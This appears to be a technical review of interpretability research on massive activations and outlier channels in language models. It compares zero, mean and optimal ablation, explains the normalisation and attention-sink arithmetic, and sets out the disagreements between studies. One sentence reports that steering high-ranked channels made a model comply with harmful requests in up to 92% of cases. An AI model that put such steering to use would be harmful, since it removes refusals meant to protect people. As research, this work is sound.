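When the activations are set to zero, both models do no better than guessing, which would score about 40% because three of the five question sets offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. When the activations are set to their means, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points in one model and 0.02 in the other.

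The mean is the same for every text, so later layers cannot use the clamped activations to distinguish one text from another. The models still performed as well as before, so these tests did not require whatever information the small variations carried. But the models did need a large value in those cells, since they failed without one. Together, the two results suggest that zeroing does damage by removing a constant the models need, rather than by removing information about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, meaning fixed numbers that a model adds regardless of its input.

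The texts in this experiment start with different words, not with the special marker that LLaMA2 can place at the start of its input. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text began with that marker, the massive activations there would be identical every time, and replacing them with their mean would change nothing. With different first words, the clamp typically changes the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B by 141, about 700 times the median magnitude, yet perplexity on WikiText stays at 5.47.

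The evidence that massive activations act as constants is slightly clearer in LLaMA2-13B than in LLaMA2-7B. In the 7B model, two of the four massive activations are at the first full stop or line break, whose location depends on the text. Mean ablation fixes the activations' values but leaves them in the same places, so it cannot rule out that the model uses their locations. In the 13B model, the massive activations are always at the first token, so their location gives no information about the text.

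Two values are also too few to show how precise the constant has to be. The models might work with half the mean or fail at 90% of it, and testing a series of values between 0 and the mean would settle this. The experiment doesn't show what the constant is for, either.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that harms the model least. Optimal ablation holds an activation or a larger component at

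$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for text $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the predictions are. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

No replacement that is independent of the text does less damage on average than $a^*$, which has the lowest expected loss of any constant, including zero and the mean. The expected loss of a randomly resampled value is an average of the losses from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If zeroing does more damage than $a^*$, lost information about the text cannot explain the difference, because $a^*$ contains none either. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

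They found that this excess usually accounted for most of the damage. They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, the optimal constant increased the loss only 11.1% as much as zero did, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

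Finding the constant takes some training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation examples no longer improves. The constants are specific to one task and one set of disabled components, so a new task or set needs new ones. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised constant could activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many such mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

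Optimal ablation has a more basic limit for large channels. It can keep whatever constant the model needs, so it cannot show that the model needs one. Replacing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations with their means already leaves its performance almost unchanged, so optimal ablation would probably give them an importance close to zero. Zero ablation makes the same four activations look indispensable. Both results would be correct, because optimal ablation measures the value of the information in the activations, while zero ablation measures the effect of removing them.

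### How often the choice changes the result

In many parts of a model, replacing activations with zero does about as much damage as replacing them with their mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, selected for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the spread between random samples of the questions.

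Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared removing circuits by replacing their activations with zeros and with the mean at each token position. A circuit is a small set of components that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. The study covered circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For circuits made of single feed-forward neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuits were found.

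Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with means can give highly correlated results that still differ in some respects. Li and Subramani also measured how much more performance on a task drops when its own neuron circuit is disabled than when another task's is. For circuits found one way, the average gap was 29.4 percentage points with zeros and 36.1 with means. In the two Llama models, neuron circuits found the other way looked less necessary with means than with zeros.

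Pochinkov and colleagues disabled random attention channels in increasing numbers. With half of them disabled, the accuracy of Mistral 7B at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when the replacement was the most common value, 49.7% when it was the mean and 48.0% when it was zero. Resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so this is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary text. The most common value did not always preserve the most accuracy. With 90% of the channels disabled in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, accuracy was 6.4% with the most common value and 11.2% with zero.

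These comparisons are poor guides to large channels. Most of the channels that Pochinkov and colleagues studied have values spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean and most common value are both close to zero. Li and Subramani chose components for their effect on a task, not for their size. According to the variance formula, the choice of replacement value should matter more when the mean is large compared with the standard deviation. That ratio is about 18 for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B and nearly 90 in LLaMA2-13B. A researcher can calculate this ratio before running any ablation.

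The replacement value also matters more when an experiment keeps a small circuit and ablates everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when he removed a circuit. When he kept only the circuit, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Mean ablation can therefore disrupt a model more than zero ablation, even though it changes each activation less. However, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models and low-resource languages, found that zero ablation was harsher and gave more variable results when only selected heads remained.

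Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a published circuit for the indirect object task. In the original evaluation, GPT-2 kept 87% of its preference for the correct name when everything outside the circuit was ablated. This percentage fell when they used resampled values instead of means, and rose when they computed the means from more prompts. Other changes, such as ablating connections between components instead of whole components, also affected the percentage, in some cases pushing it above 100%.

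The choice of replacement value can change whether a connection appears necessary, even in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. One such model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is considered part of the task.

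*Thinking Sparks!* shows how the replacement value can affect a study's conclusions. Mean ablation of either the heads associated with reasoning or those associated with the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Because this barely separated the two groups, the study switched to zero ablation, and it treats a large drop as evidence only that the model needs those heads when they are completely removed. This limit is reasonable because a difference that appears only with zeros could come from the heads' constant outputs rather than from anything they compute about a problem.

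### Matching the value to the question

When the large channels have means far from zero, clamping them to zero in one run and to their mean at the matching tokens in another is more informative than either run alone. The other replacement values are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | Replacement | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model work without this activation at all? | Zero | Nothing |
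| Does the model need the activation's variation between texts? | Mean over the same kind of token in many texts | The usual level at that token |
| Does the model need a constant there? | Zero and that mean, compared | Nothing with zero; the usual level with the mean |
| Does the model need a channel's differences between tokens? | Channel mean over all tokens | One level shared by all tokens |
| Does the model need variation beyond what position predicts? | Mean at each token position | The usual level at each position |
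| Is the channel's usual resting value enough? | Most common value | The resting value |
| How well could the model do without information from this component? | Optimal constant | Whichever constant does least harm |
| Does the model need one particular fact, such as a name? | Value from a matched prompt that changes only that fact | Everything the two prompts share |
| How much does the model suffer from a value typical of another text? | Value from a random text | The usual level and range, with the wrong information |
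| How precise does the activation have to be? | Original value plus noise scaled to the channel | A degraded copy of the original |

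## Why disabling a large channel can break a model

LLaMA2-7B fails when its massive activations are set to zero but works when they are at their usual values, so it relies on having large values there. Some possible explanations follow from the arithmetic of normalisation and attention and would apply to any number of that size. Others depend on how training shaped the rest of the model around the large channels.

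### A bigger change to the vector

Clamping moves a token's vector by the distance between the old values and the new ones:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{c}(x_c - v_c)^2}$$

The sum is over the clamped channels, where $x_c$ is a channel's original value and $v_c$ is its replacement. At the first token in LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations have average values of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, so zeroing both moves the vector by about 2,968. Zeroing two activations of the median size, 0.2, moves it by about 0.28, roughly a ten-thousandth as far. An experiment that disables equal numbers of large and small channels therefore compares changes of very different sizes.

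An outlier feature lies between these extremes. If a channel stays near 7 at every token and the other 4,095 channels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, zeroing that channel moves each token's vector by about a fifth of its length. This change is far smaller than the one from zeroing a massive activation, but it happens at every token.

The damage must depend on the direction of a change as well as its distance. Replacing the two massive activations with their means typically moves the vector by about 164, judging by the standard deviations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured. That is almost 600 times as far as zeroing two median-sized activations moves it, yet it is just as harmless. RMSNorm explains why direction matters.

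### The shared divisor in RMSNorm

Suppose that the first token's vector has 4,096 channels, two of them at 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and that the other 4,094 have a root-mean-square of 0.5. RMSNorm divides every channel by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2 + 4094 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

With the two large activations at zero, the divisor becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{4094 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 0.50$$

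All the other channels at this token then reach the next block about 93 times larger than before. An ordinary value of 0.5 arrives as 1.0 instead of 0.011. The two large channels, which used to supply 99.99% of the squared length of the block's input, now supply none of it. By contrast, zeroing two values of 0.2 at an ordinary token changes the divisor by about 0.004%.

The same calculation shows what would happen if a researcher shrank the two activations instead of removing them.

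| Share of the two activations kept | Divisor | Largest channel after division | A value of 0.5 after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.4 | 55.1 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 23.2 | 55.1 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 54.8 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 37.5 | 0.73 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |

The next block receives almost the same value from the largest channel even when that channel is at a tenth of its normal size, because the divisor shrinks with it. This explains why variation of 141 around the mean does no harm. It also means a massive activation can be much larger than necessary. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, its largest activation grew from 3,818 to 12,275, but perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4.

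RMSNorm normalizes each token separately, so zeroing the massive activations doesn't change the other tokens' divisors. The damage can reach those tokens only through attention.

### Differences between keys

A channel can be large in every key and still have no effect on attention. Let $r_j$ be the part of token $j$'s score that comes from all the other channels, $q$ the query's value in the channel of interest and $k_j$ the key's value there. The weight on token $j$ is

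$$a_j = \frac{e^{r_j + qk_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{r_l + qk_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

If $k_j$ is the same number $k$ at every token, the factor $e^{qk/\sqrt{d}}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Zeroing the channel then changes all the scores by the same amount and does not change the attention weights. The channel affects these weights only when $k_j$ differs between tokens.

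An invented example shows how much a difference can matter. A head has 128 channels, and one query channel is 10. The matching key channel is −10 at 1,000 ordinary tokens and 0 at the first token, and the other channels contribute equally to every score. Each ordinary token's score is lower than the first token's by $100/\sqrt{128} \approx 8.8$, so the first token's weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000\,e^{-8.8}} \approx 0.87$$

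Zeroing the key channel makes all 1,001 scores equal, so the first token's weight falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Setting the channel to its mean over all tokens, −9.99, has the same effect, because any constant removes the difference between tokens. Before the change, the first token gets most of the attention, but its value in this channel is the smallest in magnitude, so a search for large values would find the 1,000 ordinary tokens instead.

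The ablation can also make the head's output about eight times as large. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the output rises from about 13% of the average of the ordinary tokens' value vectors to nearly 100%.

With RoPE, the cancellation is exact only if the keys are equal after the rotation. Keys that are equal before the rotation become different in a fast-turning pair but stay nearly equal in the slowest pair, which turns by only about 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens.

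### From massive activation to attention sink

Real attention sinks resemble the invented example. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention scores across all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. From layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear, most scores for ordinary keys were negative, while those for the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Because of that gap, the softmax gave those tokens most of the attention.

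Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations through LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the massive activations. The following blocks add typically a hundred to a thousand times less to the same channels, so the large values stay in the residual stream. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which returns the channels to an ordinary range.

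For these tokens, the SiLU function in the feed-forward block leaves its input almost unchanged, so the product of the block's two projections gives an output in a large channel $c$ of approximately

$$F(h)_c \approx \lambda_c\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a unit vector and $\lambda_c$ is a gain. Squaring exaggerates differences between tokens, so a projection onto $s$ ten times as large gives an output a hundred times as large. The large channels share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

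The first token reaches this direction reliably because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it regardless of the text that follows. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they can reach this direction in a similar way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the sudden appearance of massive activations to one layer, and links it to that layer's normalisation and weights.

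RMSNorm then gives the next block nearly the same vector for each of these tokens. In one LLaMA2-7B example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 at one token and 802 and 477 at another, a difference of more than a factor of three. If the other channels again have a root-mean-square of 0.5, RMSNorm turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7.

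Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this constancy in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*. Across texts, the normalised channels of LLaMA2-7B's sink token had a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. In the attention block, ordinary queries had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sink's key and about −0.2 with ordinary keys. The value matrix mapped the sink's vector to nearly zero. A head can therefore add very little to the residual stream by attending to the sink, even though its attention weights must sum to one.

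The head's output at token $i$ has two parts, one from the sink $s$ and one from everything else:

$$o_i = a_{is}v_s + \sum_{j \ne s} a_{ij}v_j$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the first part as an implicit bias because $v_s$ is nearly the same in every text. Chen, Lee and colleagues stress that $v_s$ is close to zero, in which case the sink mainly shrinks the second part. The two descriptions are compatible because $v_s$ can be both nearly constant and close to zero.

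Zeroing the massive activations makes the token's ordinary channels about 93 times larger when they reach the key and value matrices. As a result, the queries no longer match the token's key, and its value may no longer be close to zero. Heads that were nearly idle start to pass on information from other tokens.

### Evidence from removing the spike

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the link in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They stopped the feed-forward block in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B from adding anything to the first token, rather than clamping the large channels. In the intact model, at the depths where sinks form, 85% to 100% of heads give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. After the ablation, no heads did this at any depth.

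The intervention removes everything the block writes to that token, including what it adds to ordinary channels. A narrower experiment in Pythia-410m limited only the size of the largest value. Tighter limits generally weakened the sinks, though less predictably than the broader intervention did. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found models in which the sinks partly survived. They measured attention and the geometry of the vectors, but did not report how much accuracy the ablated models lost. Their results therefore support the claim that massive activations cause sinks, but not the claim that losing the sinks breaks a model.

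A compression method from Chen, Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing the second step. It zeroes the sink tokens' activations where the massive ones would form, then inserts precomputed keys and values for those tokens in the later layers. Models compressed this way performed about as well as models compressed with leading methods of the same type. Later tokens therefore seem to need only the sink tokens' keys and values, not the massive activations that normally produce them.

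However, a massive activation does not always create a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, which excluded short contexts. Its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the usual size, but only 13% of its heads had a sink, compared with 46% in the standard model. Narrow heads also formed few sinks. With 8 channels per head, 4.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% with 128 channels, probably because a narrow head has too few channels to separate the sink's key from the ordinary ones. Sinks can also form without massive activations if the model is trained with a different kind of normalisation.

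### What the late blocks do without the spike

If the late blocks always wrote the same large negative numbers, clamping the massive activations to zero early on would produce new massive activations with the wrong sign near the end. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, block 62 would subtract 2,557 from a channel that was already close to zero.

No published experiment seems to have measured the outputs of the late blocks after removing the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied the cancellation only in intact models. Their quadratic formula suggests that the cancellation would mostly not occur after this removal, because the late feed-forward blocks also respond to a particular direction in the normalised vector, and zeroing the large channels changes that direction completely.

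Halving the activations could be worse in this respect than zeroing them. The normalised vector would barely change, so block 62 would probably still add its full correction and leave about −1,278 behind. A researcher who tests several values between zero and the mean should therefore record the size of the vector after the late blocks as well as the model's perplexity.

The closest evidence comes from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who prevented the massive activations in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors. A full-sized correction from the late blocks would have made it far longer. But the cancellation in this model happens in the last block, so the result is relevant only if they also measured the vector after that block.

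Even a failed cancellation might do limited harm. In LLaMA2-7B, only one attention block comes after block 62, so a leftover spike could affect other tokens only in that block.

### Limits on mixing between tokens

Attention makes tokens more alike by adding averages of their value vectors to each of them. If this mixing is too strong over many layers, the differences between tokens can fade. Several researchers think that sinks and massive activations prevent this. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens.

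Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so when a sink takes 87% of the attention, all the other tokens share 13%. The full stop in the LLaMA2-7B example has a vector of length 934, so an attention update of length 32 at right angles would turn it by only about 2 degrees. The same update would turn an ordinary vector of length 32 by 45 degrees. The sink also passes little to other tokens because its value vector is so small.

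The same paper reports that sinks can return without massive activations if the sink token's value vector is removed. This suggests that heads can use a token as a sink as long as attending to it is harmless, and that a massive activation is one way to make it harmless.

Measurements of attention at different depths fit this account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues scored how widely each head spreads its attention, with higher scores for more even weights. The score was above 0.7 in the early layers and fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appeared. But this correlation across layers doesn't show that extra mixing causes the infinite perplexity that follows zeroing. A more direct test would zero the massive activations while copying in the attention weights from an intact run. If the model recovered, the lost sinks would be the main cause of the damage. If it still failed,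 the cause would be the altered value vectors or something else.

### Switching neurons and training gradients

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose another mechanism in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Many neurons behave differently on either side of a threshold, and a large, steady input can keep them well away from it. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of zero and a weight of 0.1 on a channel whose normalised value is 55, so the channel adds 5.5 to its input. If the other inputs add between −2 and 2, the total is always positive, between 3.5 and 7.5. Without the large channel, the total is between −2 and 2, and a small change in the text can switch the neuron on or off.

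Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 63.7%. Zeroing the largest four also raised the average number of thresholds close to a data point from 11.7 to 43.1. In Pythia-160m, zeroing the top six activations cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1% and raised the number of nearby thresholds by about a third.

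These results are consistent with the proposed mechanism, but the ablation also changes normalisation and attention, so the results cannot show which change lowered accuracy. The supporting theorem assumes that the large channel dominates a token's input at every layer. In a language model, this is true of the few tokens with massive activations, so the theorem does not directly cover the neurons that process ordinary tokens.

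Massive activations may also have a role in training. Chen and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that sinks concentrate gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, on the sink token, and that massive activations develop in response. RMSNorm could be the mechanism, because the gradient that passes back through an ordinary channel is roughly proportional to one over the divisor. A divisor of 46.4 instead of 0.5 makes that gradient about 93 times smaller. On this account, the finished model could depend on massive activations even if they originally helped with training, because all the later weights developed with them in place.

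Massive activations also seem to form even when a model has a separate representation for the answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters in which this representation is protected. The same kind of outlier formed at the first token inside it, and a penalty meant to keep the representation sparse made the outlier stronger. This counts against the idea that massive activations are only a side effect of storing too many things in one residual stream, although both models are small.

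### Channels that favour common words

Large channels in the last layer can affect predictions much more directly, because only the final output step follows them. That step computes a token's score by multiplying each channel's activation by an output weight for that token and adding the results. Suppose a channel has an activation of 20 and an output weight of 0.1 for "the" and −0.05 for a rare word. It adds 2 to the score of "the" and subtracts 1 from the score of the rare word. This difference of 3 multiplies the probability of "the" relative to the rare word by about 20, and zeroing the channel removes this effect.

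Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found channels of this kind in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They counted a last-layer channel as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such channels out of several thousand.

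| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers at zero | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

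Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most models, zeroing the outliers made predictions more varied, with fewer common words. With everything except the outliers zeroed, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

OPT-13b has the most extreme outliers of the eight models, at 29 standard deviations above the average magnitude, yet disabling them barely harms the model. Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers' contributions to the score of the token they favour almost cancel out. Stable-12b does not fit the word-frequency explanation either, because disabling its outliers made its predictions less varied.

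The link with frequency may also depend on the type of model. Macocco and colleagues contrast their result with that of Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Puccetti and colleagues found that outlier dimensions in BERT's hidden layers were larger for more frequent input words, but removing these dimensions seemed to make BERT predict common words more often, not less. The two teams studied different models and defined outliers differently, which could explain the disagreement.

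None of this explains why LLaMA2-7B failed. These last-layer channels are large for most inputs, and Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of their models. Disabling the channels also did less damage. Stable-12b lost the most accuracy but still kept about 61% of it, whereas LLaMA2-7B did no better than guessing.

### A constant or a detector of content?

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that very large channels detect the subject of a text, and they disagree with the view that these channels hold constants. They sampled questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then used half the sample to choose channels and the other half to test them. To rank the channels for a subject, they averaged each channel's value over all the tokens in a question, took the magnitude, and averaged that over questions and layers.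 They then zeroed single channels at every token and layer.

Zeroing the top channel for each subject reduced the average accuracy of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, by 11.4 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the top two channels separately reduced accuracy by 37.6 and 49.9 points, while zeroing the fifth reduced it by 0.2. One would also expect the losses to shrink this sharply after the first few channels if the top channels held massive activations that the whole model needed.

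Roh and colleagues have good evidence that some fairly large channels carry information about the subject of a question. The evidence comes mainly from the tokens at which each channel is largest. In Gemma-2-2b-it, channel 2106 is high at "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "fatty" in biology questions, and 73% of its top 100 tokens in that subject are biological terms. In mathematics questions, most of its top tokens are general words. Its variance is 80 in biology and 34 in mathematics, so it is not a fixed constant.

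Channel 334, which ranks highest in both subjects, is harder to interpret. These are some of its values, averaged over layers, in two of the questions that Roh and colleagues published.

| Token | Biology question | Mathematics question |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2,043.9 | 2,043.9 |
| "The" (first word) | 325.6 | 325.6 |
| "biology" or "mathematics" | 147.3 | 146.6 |
| "school" | 131.3 | 131.3 |
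| "questions" | 118.0 | 118.0 |

The channel's activation is only about 30 higher at the subject words than at the word "questions". It is large at ordinary words too, with an average magnitude of 115 over biology questions, and much larger at the start marker. The channel therefore seems to combine a massive activation, a high steady level and some information about content. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, no channel with massive activations was also an outlier feature.

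Zeroing channel 334 removes all three parts together. If the channel has a mean of 115 at ordinary tokens and a standard deviation as high as 30, then by the variance formula, removing the constant would account for about 94% of the mean squared change at those tokens, and removing the variation for about 6%. These figures exclude the change at the start marker. The loss of accuracy could come from removing any of these parts, so it is weak evidence that the model needs the channel to recognise biology.

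To check whether the damage depends on the subject, Roh and colleagues zeroed a channel that ranked highly for one subject, then compared the effect with that of zeroing a channel of equal rank from a random other subject. In the comparison with the largest effect, accuracy fell by 5.2 points when they zeroed the subject's own channel and by 1.9 when they zeroed the other. This supports some specialisation among the lower-ranked channels. It is little evidence either way about channel 334, because that channel ranks first in several subjects and so could not differ between them.

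The other evidence comes from steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering only the high-ranked channels made a model comply with harmful requests in up to 92% of cases, compared with less than 60% for the same number of random channels. Steering 100 of Gemma's 2,304 channels raised MMLU accuracy by 1.47 points on average, almost as much as the 1.51 points from steering all of them. So the large channels can influence behaviour, but channels that are effective to steer don't always store information about a subject.

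Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Site | Tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Residual stream, at the layer where massive activations appear | The one or two tokens with massive activations | Constant bias |
| Chen, Lee and colleagues | Normalised input to the attention block | Sink tokens | Constant vector |
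| Macocco and colleagues | Last layer | The last token of each passage | Preference for common words |
| Roh and colleagues | Residual stream at every layer | All tokens, including the start marker | Detector of subject matter |

The two groups may also have studied different channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list channels 788, 1384 and 4062 as having massive activations in Llama 3 8B. Roh and colleagues describe channels 1298, 3516 and 4055 as subject detectors in Llama-3.1-8B. None of the numbers match, but the models are different versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

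Two further ablations of channel 334 could separate the explanations. The first would zero the channel only at the start marker. The activation there is the same in every question, so it cannot carry information about the subject. If this ablation reproduced most of the 11.4-point loss, the constant activation would be responsible. The second would leave the start marker alone and hold the channel at its average for ordinary tokens everywhere else. This would keep the channel's steady level but remove the differences between tokens such as "biology" and "questions". A large loss in biology would then be much better evidence that the model uses the channel to track what a text is about.

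## Large channels that can be removed and small ones that cannot

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the LLaMA2 experiment on 18 models and found that zeroing massive activations hardly affects several of them, so an activation's size does not determine its importance. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. These are the results for eight of the others.

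| Model | WikiText perplexity, intact | WikiText perplexity, massive activations at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to zero makes LLaMA-3.2-3B useless, while Phi-4 and OPT-6.7B work about as well as before. When Owen and colleagues set them to their mean instead, WikiText perplexity stayed within 0.02 of its intact value in all 17 models. Massive activations therefore act much like constants in all 17, but only some of the models depend on them.

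For LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,977 after zeroing, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues reported infinity. The difference matters little because the model fails in both experiments.

### No reliable predictor

Neither the size of the massive activations nor the number of parameters explains which models fail. In the Gemma 3 models, the massive activations exceed the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500. That is at least 25 times the peak in LLaMA2-7B, yet zeroing them raises the perplexity of Gemma-3-12B by only 0.03 points. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model degrades badly, while the 1-billion and 12-billion models hardly degrade.

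The type of feed-forward block is a slightly better guide to whether a model tolerates the ablation. Four of the five models with an older, ungated block tolerate it, compared with four of the twelve with a gated block. But Falcon-7B has no gate and its perplexity rises tenfold, while Phi-4 has a gated block and barely changes. Owen and colleagues also noticed that models tend to fail if their massive activations appear abruptly, stay level through the middle layers and vanish abruptly. Gemma-7B breaks this pattern, with a perplexity above $10^{24}$ after zeroing. They found no clear indicator of which models would fail.

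Part of the difference could come from the method. Falcon-2-11B builds up its massive activations in several steps, so later layers can still add to them after they are zeroed at the first step. This single intervention raises perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. Zeroing the same channels at every later layer would show whether the model needs them.

Many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence token before the first word. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only when this token is present, so a researcher who leaves it out will find none to disable. These models also predict text much worse without it.

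| Model | With the token | With the token, massive activations at zero | Without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 57.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.28 |

Removing the token degrades Gemma-2-9B far more than zeroing the massive activations does. The model must therefore depend on something else about the token, unless later layers restore the zeroed activations. LLaMA-3.2-3B does not need the token, probably because the massive activations can appear on the first ordinary word instead.

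Massive activations also vary in location. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, Owen and colleagues found them at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" as well as at first tokens and punctuation. Code that overwrites activations only at the first token and the first full stop would miss some of them.

### Two channels in BERT

An early experiment on BERT compared size with position directly. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, disabled channels through the parameters of LayerNorm, which is the last step of each BERT layer. LayerNorm standardises a token's vector and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_c$ and a learned bias $\beta_c$ to each channel:

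$$y_c = \gamma_c\,\hat{x}_c + \beta_c$$

Setting the scale and bias of channel $c$ to zero clamps the channel to zero at every token. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for channels whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, which has 768 channels and 12 layers, they found two, channels 308 and 381. Disabling both in every layer changes 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. This raised the loss on WikiText from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 10 to 93. Disabling two random channels instead gave a loss of 2.31.

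They then disabled the same number of parameters, chosen by size alone from anywhere in the model. Disabling the 24 largest biases and their matching scales raised the loss to 3.42, and disabling the 24 largest scales and their matching biases raised it to 2.74. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore attribute the damage to large scales and biases that occur together in the same channel throughout the model, rather than to magnitude alone.

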